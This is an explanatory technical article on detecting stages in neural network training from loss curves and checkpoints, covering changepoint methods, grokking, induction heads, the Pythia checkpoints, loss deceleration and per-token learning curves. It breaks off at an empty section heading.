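# Detecting stages in neural network training from loss curves and checkpoints

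## What is a training stage, and what can a detector see?

Stage detection is the attempt to divide a neural network's training run into periods using measurements from the run. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. At each training step, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A run can last hundreds of thousands of steps, and at some of them the developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

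An analyst has a dense record of losses and far fewer checkpoints, but can later measure almost anything from those checkpoints. The problem is to find where the run changed character without specifying in advance which skill the network was learning. The loss curve often looks smooth, but this is only weak evidence that nothing happened. Trott notes in *How a model got its weights* that each point on the curve averages over many predictions, so a model could learn parts of speech, grammar and word meanings at different times without the average showing it.

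A stage is a stretch of training within which a chosen description of the model stays the same or changes steadily. A stage boundary is the step, or short range of steps, where one stage ends and the next begins, and a transition is the change that happens there. Training can be validly divided in more than one way, depending on the description chosen. Trott recounts a comparison by Tyler Chang and co-authors between small language models and n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the last few words in a corpus. The language models came closest to plain word frequencies at around step 1,000, then to two-word, three-word, four-word and five-word statistics. Another study that Trott describes compared runs with different random seeds and found roughly four phases: the runs start out uniform, converge sharply, diverge, and (mostly in larger models) slowly converge again.

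Much of the literature calls the change at a boundary between stages a "phase transition". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution from Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so the term is a metaphor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the term for any qualitative shift, without assuming that behaviour and internal structure change together or abruptly. The plainer term "transition" is less likely to suggest a thermodynamic process or an abrupt change.

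### Five things that people call a boundary

The classical changepoint is a **jump in level**. The method cuts a series into segments and charges each segment for the distance of its points from their own mean. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses squared distances, so that a segment made up of the readings $x_a, \dots, x_b$, with mean $m$, costs

$$(x_a - m)^2 + \dots + (x_b - m)^2$$

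The best division into segments minimises the total fitting error plus a penalty that grows with the number of cuts. Without the penalty, the best division would cut at every point, since a one-point segment has no error. The same method detects changes of slope if each segment is fitted with a straight line instead of its mean.

A third definition picks the **point of greatest acceleration**. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the step at which a measurement $f$ bends most sharply, comparing the change over the next $\Delta$ steps with the change over the previous $\Delta$:

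$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\, [f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

On a rising score, this formula marks the point where the score starts to climb quickly. On a falling loss, it marks the point where the drop levels out, and finding the start of the drop requires the opposite sign.

Others look for a **plateau**. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. The paper puts boundaries at the plateaus, where the coefficient's slope crosses zero, so the stages are the climbs and descents between them. Finally, a boundary can be a **switch of state**. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) fits a hidden Markov model, which represents a series of measurements as the output of a series of unseen discrete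 states. Each change of state is a candidate boundary.

These definitions give different results even on a curve with no noise, such as a made-up loss recorded every 1,000 steps up to step 16,000. The loss stays at 4.0 until step 4,000, then falls by 0.1 per 1,000 steps until step 6,000, by 0.6 per 1,000 until step 9,000, and by 0.1 per 1,000 until step 12,000. It then stays at 1.7.

| Definition of a boundary | Date on this curve |
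|---|---|
| End of the first plateau | 4,000 |
| Greatest acceleration of the fall | 6,000 |
| Jump in level, with a single cut | 8,000 (first reading of the new segment) |
| Formula of Chen and colleagues as written, $\Delta$ = 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Start of the second plateau | 12,000 |
| Change of slope, with as many cuts as there are bends | 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 |
| Switch of state, with three states that group readings by level | 7,000 and 9,000 |

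The dates span the whole drop, so two methods whose dates differ by a few thousand steps on a real run may have detected the same event.

They may also be dating different events. *The Ignition Index* (2026) ran PELT, a standard algorithm for finding jumps in level, on an index computed from probing tasks at 19 checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter model. It found a changepoint at step 256, where the index's mean rose from about 40 to 66. The paper contrasts this with the formation of induction heads (described below) at about step 2,000. The gap is much too wide to be a matter of definition, so the index probably tracks something else. The changepoint is also weak evidence for a general stage, because the same procedure found no significant changepoint for a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

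As given here, all of these procedures work after the fact. Chen and colleagues' formula needs a reading from $\Delta$ steps past the boundary, and optimal segmentation uses the complete series. Barez and colleagues similarly complain that nearly all demonstrations of early warning in the wider field come from analyzing saved checkpoints after training has finished.

### Grokking

Grokking is a jump in accuracy on unseen data long after the network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97. When they used half of the division table as training data, accuracy on that half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely changed before step 100,000 and came close to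 perfect only near step 1,000,000.

The most closely studied case is modular addition, in which the network is given $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch (a full pass over the data). They worked out the trained network's algorithm, which places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, at five key frequencies. Knowing the frequencies let them go back through training and measure the loss with only those frequencies left in the outputs (restricted loss) and the training loss with only those frequencies removed (excluded loss).

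The run has three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorises its training pairs. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit for real addition forms. Excluded loss rises and the weights shrink during this phase, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) removes the memorised solution and the test loss suddenly drops.

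This makes grokking hard to use as a benchmark, because the correct date for the transition depends on what is tracked. It happens at about epoch 9,400 judging by test loss, but begins 8,000 epochs earlier judging by the mechanism. The phases also lack sharp boundaries. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) repeated the analysis on networks learning to combine elements of mathematical groups and found the same phases, but called them "partially overlapping".

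The date of grokking also differs between set-ups. *ExPLAIND* (2025) also trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, but its training accuracy was nearly perfect around step 800 and its test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939. Power and colleagues found, for one group operation, that when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, the gap between training and test loss disappears when there is enough data. A test of a detector therefore has to establish when grokking happened in the run being tested.

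### Induction heads

The other reference case comes from transformer language models, which use attention heads to draw on earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token's predecessor into that token, so ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies them by feeding the model a random sequence twice and checking whether a head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability.

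In models with more than one layer, these heads appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the total loss showed a small bump and the models became much better at using long contexts. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The later token's loss was lower by under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the window and by about 0.4 nats after it, and the gap then held for the rest of training.

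Two findings support treating this as a real event in learning. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. And when Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do what normally takes two, one-layer models also acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The exact dates are less reliable, because Olsson and colleagues chose the edges of the window from the derivative of their long-context score and had only 15 points in time for their large models. The individual heads may also have changed less abruptly than their combined effect. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like and together produced the sharp change.

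### The Pythia and PolyPythias checkpoints

Research on training stages needs runs with many public checkpoints, and much of it uses Pythia, a suite of ten language models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters with open data and weights. Each original run has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run processes about 300 billion.

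With only one run per size, we cannot tell whether a boundary is a property of the training set-up or an accident of that run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), changing only the random seeds that set the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. The new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints and brought the total, with the original runs, to ten per size and fifty in all. In two of the runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, the loss spiked and the final accuracy fell well outside the range of the others. A hidden Markov model fitted to statistics of the weights also distinguishes these two runs from the rest.

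On this grid, the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens runs from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and contains only one checkpoint, step 2,000. Van der Wal and colleagues associate induction heads with step 1,000, and *The Ignition Index* associates them with step 2,000. With checkpoints this far apart, there is little point in arguing over which is closer.

### Skill-agnostic and probe-based detection

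Probe-based detection locates a transition by testing every checkpoint for one ability or structure chosen in advance. Examples are the repeated-sequence test for induction heads and restricted loss in modular addition, which could only be defined after analyzing how the trained network worked. Skill-agnostic detection looks for boundaries in measurements that aren't tied to a particular ability, such as the total loss, the size of the weights or the local learning coefficient. The two approaches differ in the series they analyze, and the same changepoint algorithm can process either kind. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* applies the jump-in-level formula to the gap between a model's scores on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This is probe-based detection because the gap measures a chosen ability, even though the formula isn't specific to grammar. Probes give a more specific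 answer, but they can't detect a transition that nobody thought to test for.

One practical reason to find stage boundaries is to choose which checkpoints to study. 154 copies of a model are too many to analyse by hand, and if a change falls between two particular checkpoints, the components that changed in between are the natural candidates for the cause. In Chen and colleagues' language models, a single steep drop in the loss contained two onsets, first of attention heads that follow syntax and then of grammatical ability. A checkpoint between the two has the internal structure but not yet the behaviour that depends on it.

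Another reason to detect stages is to time evaluations. Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear after a little more training, testing an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model. With a reliable boundary detector, developers would at least know when an earlier test was out of date and worth repeating.

According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, laboratories already watch for runs that go wrong by comparing the loss with the value predicted by scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to model size and computing budget. Laboratories flag a run early if its loss drifts from the prediction. Biderman and colleagues would like to monitor other properties too, so that a laboratory could, for instance, change the data before a model has firmly memorised sensitive text. The loss alone can miss failures. *Improving Signals,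 Declining Encoder* (2026) describes such cases in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels. The loss kept improving while the usable information in the network's representations declined, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss came from after the decline had begun.

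## Can stage boundaries be read off the total loss curve?

The total loss is the easiest series to search for stages because training runs already record it at every step. Some boundaries are visible in it, including a steep drop that experiments link to learning grammar. But the loss falls throughout training, and its noise carries over from one step to the next. Both cause standard methods to report boundaries that don't exist. Whether a slowdown counts as a boundary also depends on the axes used to plot the curve.

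### Cost, penalty and search

The standard tool is changepoint analysis. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, describe each method by its cost function, its search method and its constraint on the number of changes. If $m$ cuts divide the readings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ into consecutive segments $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_m$, the best cuts are usually those with the lowest value of

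$$\mathcal{C}(S_0) + \mathcal{C}(S_1) + \dots + \mathcal{C}(S_m) + \beta m$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ measures how badly a simple model fits one segment, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each cut.

The cost function determines which changes the method can find. The cost functions already described find jumps in level and changes of slope. Another measures the error in predicting each reading from the few before it, so it finds changes in how the series depends on its own past.

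The penalty determines how many changes the method finds. If it is too small, some cuts only follow the noise, and if it is too large, the method finds only the biggest changes or none. For costs equal to twice the negative log-likelihood, Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, list $2p$ and $p \log n$ as common choices, where $p$ is the number of parameters that each extra changepoint adds. A jump in level adds two parameters, the new mean and the time of the jump. If the cost is instead measured in squared distance and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the second choice becomes $2\sigma^2 \log n$.

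That leaves the search. There are $2^{99}$ ways to divide 100 readings, but a recursion avoids trying them all. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest total for the first $s$ readings. The best division of those readings must end with some last segment, starting just after reading $t$, and everything before $t$ must itself be divided in the best way. So

$$F(s) = \min_{t<s}\, \left[F(t) + \mathcal{C}(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_s) + \beta\right], \qquad F(0) = -\beta$$

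A computer solves this for $s = 1$, then $s = 2$, and so on to $n$. The work grows with the square of $n$ because each new reading requires comparing all earlier values of $t$. PELT, the algorithm of Killick and colleagues, discards many of those values. For the usual costs, if $F(t) + \mathcal{C}(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_s) \ge F(s)$, then a last cut at $t$ cannot beat a last cut at $s$ for any later reading, so PELT drops $t$. This does not change the answer. Binary segmentation, an older method, makes the best single cut and then repeats this on each side. It is faster but can miss the best overall division.

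PELT's computation grows linearly with $n$ if, among other conditions, longer series contain more changepoints. Killick and colleagues note that sampling a fixed period more often need not add changepoints. Logging a training run more finely is an example, so PELT may save less computation there. In Python, most analysts would use ruptures, the library that accompanies the review by Truong and colleagues. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026), which introduces newer software for detecting changes as data arrive, still calls ruptures the primary library for analysing a complete series.

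Exact search doesn't help if the cost function is wrong for the series, and the jump-in-level cost is wrong for a falling loss. For example, suppose 100 readings fall in a straight line by 0.01 each, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The rate of decline never changes, but with the jump cost and a penalty of $2\sigma^2 \log n$ (here 0.023), the lowest-cost division approximates the slope with about nine flat steps, which produces about eight false boundaries. Fitting a line to each segment solves the problem for this series, but real loss curves bend, and a piecewise-linear fit will split a smooth bend in the same way.

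### CUSUM and Bayesian versions

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, tests for a single shift in level. As Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, define it, the statistic after $k$ readings is

$$C_k = (y_1 + \dots + y_k) - k\,\bar{y}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the whole series. If the level is constant, the first $k$ readings add up to about $k$ times the overall mean, so $C_k$ stays near zero. A shift in level moves $C_k away from zero, and it is furthest from zero near the changepoint. The test divides the largest absolute value of $C_k$ by $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ and compares the result with what chance alone would produce. A steadily falling loss would also produce a large value without any changepoint, because its early readings lie above the overall mean. An analyst therefore has to subtract a trend first, and the choice of trend affects the result.

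Bayesian methods return probabilities instead of a single list of cuts. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) updates, after every reading, a probability distribution over the time since the last changepoint, so it can run during training. Other Bayesian methods work on the finished series. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses one to find words at which a language model's eventual answer shifts. The method fits a line to each segment and gives the probability of a changepoint at every position, as well as a distribution over the number of changepoints. The paper treats a series as changed only if having at least one changepoint is more than nine times as probable as having none. The same output would be useful for a loss curve, because it would show a boundary several thousand steps wide as probability spread over those steps rather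 than placing it misleadingly at a single step. But the accuracy of the probabilities depends on how well the method models the noise.

### Why the noise in a loss curve causes trouble

Most default settings assume that noise is independent, meaning that the error in one reading carries no information about the error in the next. With independent noise, a long run of readings above the fitted level is very unlikely, so the method treats such a run as evidence of a change. If errors persist from one reading to the next (autocorrelation), such runs occur even without a change.

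*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) shows how severe this can be. Its simulations used series of 500 readings with no changepoints, in which each error carried over a fixed share of the previous one. The table gives the average number of changepoints per series that PELT and wild binary segmentation, a randomised variant of binary segmentation, reported across 1,000 series.

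| Share of each error carried over | PELT | Wild binary segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 3.85 |
| 0.50 | 1.36 | 16.03 |
| 0.75 | 12.65 | 30.77 |

One remedy is to estimate the carry-over first and then search the part of each reading that the previous one doesn't predict. This cut PELT's false changepoints at a share of 0.75 from 12.65 to 0.01, but it also made real changes harder to find. When the series contained three jumps, PELT found 1.59 on average. Another remedy is to raise the penalty in line with the autocorrelation, by a factor of 7 for a share of 0.75. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) tries this on an example and still gets too many changepoints, because the noise estimate follows the data too closely and comes out too low.

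Changes of slope have the same problem. In climate research, for example, some analyses find a surge in the rate of global warming after the well-established change of trend around 1974. Grantham and colleagues report that about 53% of each year's error carries over to the next. Once the analysis accounts for this, the surge is no longer statistically significant, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

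Loss curves have autocorrelated noise because consecutive losses come from almost the same weights. If an update makes the network slightly worse, the loss stays high until later updates correct it. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes oscillations in the loss that become slower as training continues, so the amount of autocorrelation changes over a run.

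Smoothing the loss curve makes false stage boundaries more likely. Mircea and colleagues replace each loss with the average over the most recent sixth of the run so far, which at step 6,000 means the last 1,000 steps. Neighbouring values of the smoothed curve therefore share nearly all of their data. This is reasonable before fitting one curve to the whole run, but a changepoint algorithm with default settings would report the remaining slow waves as real shifts.

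*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) freezes a checkpoint and uses it to score batches of data that arrive later. The scores are independent as long as the source of the data stays the same, and a shift in them signals that the data have changed. They can't show when learning entered a new stage, because a frozen network doesn't learn.

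### What the break rule found in BERT

The rule of Chen and colleagues avoids these assumptions because it doesn't model the noise. It picks the step where the slope of a curve increases most. Some step always has the greatest increase, so the rule returns one even for a curve with no boundary. On a loss that falls smoothly as a power of the step number, it returns the earliest step it can evaluate, because such a curve bends most at the start. The rule can estimate when a transition happened, but other evidence is needed to show that there was one.

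For BERT, that evidence is fairly good. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Chen and colleagues trained three runs of its base version from different seeds, on books and Wikipedia, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In all three, the loss fell steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. To divide up this drop, they applied the rule to two probe scores rather than to the loss. The first score compares the strongest attention links between words with the grammatical links in a human-annotated corpus, and its break came at the start of the drop. The second measures accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and its break came in the later part of the drop. This division is not visible in the total loss curve.

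Chen and colleagues checked whether the breaks appeared only because the optimiser had started taking longer steps. The learning rate had finished its warm-up at step 10,000 and was declining steadily. The breaks also remained when they replaced the step count with the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, or the approximate length of the path they had travelled.

An intervention provides more convincing evidence. Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that discouraged attention between grammatically linked words. When they kept this term throughout training, neither break appeared clearly, and the loss after 100,000 steps was 2.02 instead of 1.77. So the steep drop does seem to depend on learning syntax, although the extra term may have affected related structures too.

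The same intervention shows that a break in the loss is weak evidence about its cause. The suppressed models had their own break at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy that relies on words from a wider context. The loss curves alone would show that both kinds of model had a period of rapid improvement, but not that they had learned different things.

### Why the choice of axes matters

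The drop in BERT's loss is an unusually clear case because the loss fell slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. More often, a loss curve only flattens, and whether it shows a boundary can depend on the choice of axes.

A smooth loss curve can follow a single formula throughout training, such as $L = 10\,t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the step. The loss on this curve is 5.01 at step 1,000, 3.98 at step 10,000 and 3.16 at step 100,000. The table shows the result of joining these three points with straight lines on different axes.

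| Axes | Slope from 1,000 to 10,000 | Slope from 10,000 to 100,000 | Apparent change at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against step | −0.115 per 1,000 steps | −0.0091 per 1,000 steps | Over 12 times slower |
| Loss against the logarithm of the step | −1.03 per tenfold increase in steps | −0.82 per tenfold increase in steps | 1.26 times slower |
| Logarithm of loss against logarithm of step | −0.1 | −0.1 | None |

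Step 10,000 looks like a major boundary on ordinary axes only because it was the middle reading. With readings at 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000, the same slowdown would appear at step 20,000.

Logarithmic axes can also make a boundary appear where there is none. A loss of $4 - t/100{,}000$ falls in a straight line on ordinary axes, from 3.99 at step 1,000 to 3.9 at step 10,000 and 3.0 at step 100,000. On log-log axes, the curve is on average more than 11 times as steep between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which looks like a sudden improvement.

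The choice of axes determines what a loss curve with no stage boundary is expected to look like. For language models, a straight line on log-log axes is the most defensible baseline, since losses often follow power laws quite closely. On linear axes, a speed-up is better evidence of a boundary than a slowdown. A falling power law always slows down on these axes, so it can produce apparent slowdowns but not an accelerating drop like BERT's.

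### Loss deceleration

Mircea and colleagues still find a bend when they plot the loss on log-log axes. In their language models, the loss follows a nearly straight line early in training and then a much flatter one. They call this change "loss deceleration".

They trained six models of 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps, with about half a million tokens per step and a learning rate that stayed constant after 2,000 steps of warm-up. They also analysed the published loss curves of two larger models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. To each curve they fitted a power law with one break:

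$$L(t) = b\,t^{-c_0}\left(1 + (t/t_d)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Well before step $t_d$, the bracket is close to 1 and the loss falls along a line of slope $-c_0$. Well after it, the slope is $-(c_0 + c_1)$. Because $c_1$ is negative, the later line is flatter. The number $f$ sets how gradual the bend is. Three quantities then summarise the curve: the step of the break $t_d$, the loss $L_d = b\,t_d^{-c_0}$ at which the two lines cross, and the later rate of improvement $r_d = c_0 + c_1$. Together they predict the loss at a later step $T$:

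$$\hat{L}_T = L_d\,(t_d/T)^{r_d}$$

For the 14-million-parameter model, this predicts a final loss of 3.86, and the actual value was 3.88. The predictions for the other models are also within about 1%. The table gives the fits for five of the eight models. The last column is calculated from $t_d$ and $f$, and shows the steps over which the middle 80% of the change in slope takes place.

| Model | $t_d$ | $L_d$ | Rate before ($c_0$) | Rate after ($r_d$) | Extent of the bend (steps) |
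|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 3,800–9,200 |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.21 | 0.023 | 2,800–12,700 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 2,000–10,800 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 700–19,700 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 900–24,400 |

Doubling the number of training steps lowers the smallest model's loss by about 11% before the break and by less than 1% after it. Larger models mostly reach a lower loss before they slow down, and they improve faster afterwards. The timing of the break varies much less with model size. It comes at step 5,900 in the 14-million-parameter model and at step 4,600 in the 472-million-parameter model, which is 34 times as large.

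Mircea and colleagues call the slowdown abrupt, which is fair for the smallest model. For the OLMo models, though, the bend extends over a 28-fold range of steps, so any single step chosen to mark it is rather arbitrary. The OLMo runs also used different batch sizes and sequence lengths, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

The fit allows exactly one break, so it can't show whether no breaks or two would describe the curve better. It also assumes that the loss could in principle fall to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss should have a floor above zero, and a power law that levels off towards a floor also bends on log-log axes. A floor probably doesn't explain the break, though. A power law with a floor is a special case of the formula above, with $f = 1/c_0$. For the smallest model, $1/c_0$ is about 6, but the fitted $f$ is 0.20, so the observed bend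 is far sharper than a floor alone would produce.

The step at which the break occurs also depends on the training recipe. In a separate set of runs with 144-million-parameter models, it came at about step 5,650 with AdamW, the usual optimiser, and at about step 1,570 with a newer one called Muon. Letting the learning rate decay also made the break come earlier in every model, typically by several hundred steps or more. Batch size had surprisingly little effect. When Mircea and colleagues raised it from 1 million to 4 million tokens, the break moved only from step 5,120 to step 4,893, even though the model had seen almost four times as much text by then. The break therefore seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of data, which would be odd if it marked the point at which the model had seen enough text to learn something specific.

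The explanation that Mircea and colleagues propose isn't about a particular skill either. They call it zero-sum learning: after the break, updates that lower the loss on some tokens raise it on others by nearly as much. To measure this, they take the change in loss $\Delta\ell_i$ of each token $i$ between two checkpoints and compute the share of the movement that cancels out:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

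$D$ is 0 if every token improves and 1 if improvements and deteriorations balance exactly. The change in the total loss equals the average size of the token changes multiplied by $1 - D$, so a slowdown can come from smaller changes or from more cancellation. During deceleration, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which accounts for a tenfold slowdown. The average size fell only from 0.75 to 0.5, which accounts for a 1.5-fold slowdown, so individual losses were still changing substantially when the total had almost stopped changing.

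This is good evidence about the source of the slowdown, but weaker evidence for a boundary at a definite step. Mircea and colleagues computed $D$ between steps $t$ and $2t$, so the interval grew during training. When they used a constant interval of 1,000 steps, $D$ rose sooner and was already near its maximum by the break. They trace the cancellation to gradients that pull the weights in opposite directions for different tokens. This opposition also peaks around the break, but it is still unclear why it builds up then.

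### What the total conceals

Zero-sum learning can hide stage boundaries in the total loss curve. When $D$ is 0.95, about 52.5% of all movement in the token losses is improvement and 47.5% is deterioration, and the total shows only the difference. A model could acquire one ability and partly lose another in the same thousand steps while the curve stayed almost level. Zero-sum learning occurs in the later part of training, which is most of the run.

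Sudden improvements on small groups of examples are just as hard to see. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a certain skill, and the model's loss on those tokens suddenly drops by 2 nats, which makes the right answer about seven times as probable. The total loss falls by only 0.002. Near the break, the fitted curve for the 472-million-parameter model typically misses the smoothed loss by about 0.04, or about 20 times as much. A changepoint algorithm with a penalty low enough to detect a step of 0.002 would also report many spurious boundaries caused by noise.

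Chen and colleagues saw something similar in the BERT models whose syntax they had suppressed. After the break near step 6,000, the validation loss declined smoothly while the models' ability to predict a masked word from a short excerpt improved in separate bursts, first for the longer excerpts and then for progressively shorter ones. The bursts became visible only when Chen and colleagues scored each excerpt length separately.

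## What appears when the loss is split by token or example?

Chen and colleagues found bursts in BERT's learning by scoring each excerpt length separately, but they had to decide in advance how to split the loss. A skill-agnostic detector has to find a useful split itself, usually starting from the loss on every token at every checkpoint. Many of these curves drop suddenly, and the drops tend to come at similar times in runs with different seeds. Turning the drops into stages is harder because it requires finding groups of tokens whose losses change together for a common reason.

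### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

A sudden drop in the loss on a small group of tokens barely changes the mean. If the loss on 1% of tokens falls by 2 nats at once, the mean falls by only 0.02 nats. Suppose the text consists of 100 such groups, each requiring a different skill to predict, and the loss on a different group drops every 1,000 steps. The mean then falls by 2 nats over 100,000 steps in what looks like a straight line, although the model learned every group suddenly. If the gaps between drops grow longer, the mean falls more and more slowly, as it does in a typical training run.

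Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested whether real loss curves arise in this way. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each validation token $i$:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_i(t-\tau_i)}}\right]$$

The learning time $\tau_i$ is the midpoint of the drop in token $i$'s loss, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $k_i$ is its steepness and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss afterwards. The average of the fitted curves closely matches the actual loss. The loss also falls at much the same rate if every token gets the same average drop and only the learning times differ. The number of tokens learned at a given time declines roughly as a power law, and this mostly determines the shape of the total loss curve.

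These fits show that a smooth total loss is compatible with sudden learning. They are weaker evidence that each token has one sudden drop, because the formula assigns a midpoint to any curve, and using the same formula for every token partly explains why the fitted drops look alike. In a smaller experiment, the staggered learning is visible without fitting a formula. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with equal numbers of expressions at each of ten length levels, and scored only the answers. The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, while the loss averaged over all lengths fell almost in a straight line.

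Individual tokens can be learned suddenly without dividing training into stages. If their learning times are spread out smoothly, as in a power law, no step stands out. For there to be a boundary, either the loss on many tokens must drop at about the same time or the kind of token being learned must change. Wang and colleagues do find that, on average, tokens from books and general web text are learned earlier than code, and tokens that need a long context are learned later than those that need a short one. But these averages shift gradually, so there is no obvious place to put a boundary.

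### What changed when induction heads formed

The losses on many tokens did change together when induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues took 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded the loss on each one at every checkpoint. In a two-dimensional summary of these losses, the path from checkpoint to checkpoint turned sharply for every model with more than one layer while its induction heads were forming.

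When a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book were compared before and after the window, most of the differences involved repeated text. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying from earlier text would produce both effects, so the deterioration is as informative as the improvement, but the two partly cancel in the total loss.

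This split explains a transition that Olsson and colleagues had already dated using their long-context score. A detector not designed for a specific skill would have to find both the transition window and the relevant tokens.

### Does a token drop at the same time in every run?

Grouping tokens by when their loss drops is of little use unless the timing is similar across runs. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five language models of 124 million parameters each, with different seeds and data orders, and saved 222 checkpoints of each. They fitted a flexible curve to the loss of each of 1 million tokens of unseen text. A token counts as learned when its curve first reaches the midpoint between the loss of random guessing and the curve's minimum.

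These dates, measured on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. A token's whole curve was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Increases in loss also recurred across runs. For example, in a text advertising the app tool fastlane, the loss on the second half of the name rose and fell in a similar pattern in all five runs.

The agreement is imperfect. A correlation of 0.84 leaves almost 30% of the variance in the dates unexplained, and 0.07% of a million curves is 700 curves. Wang and colleagues compared two arithmetic models trained on different mixtures of short and long expressions, using 5,955 examples whose drops they could date in both. The two orders had a correlation of 0.87, but individual ranks differed more among examples learned late. Late drops that coincide in one run may therefore occur at different times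 in another.

Stable timing makes noise an unlikely explanation for most drops. It doesn't show that tokens with matching curves share a skill, because simple word statistics also produce stable timing. For example, Chang and colleagues found that models learn frequent tokens earlier. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and two other types of language model. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that the models gave to words. All the models' predictions also came to resemble those of longer and longer n-grams in the same order. So two tokens could have matching curves in every run simply because they are equally predictable from word counts.

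### Grouping tokens by their loss curves

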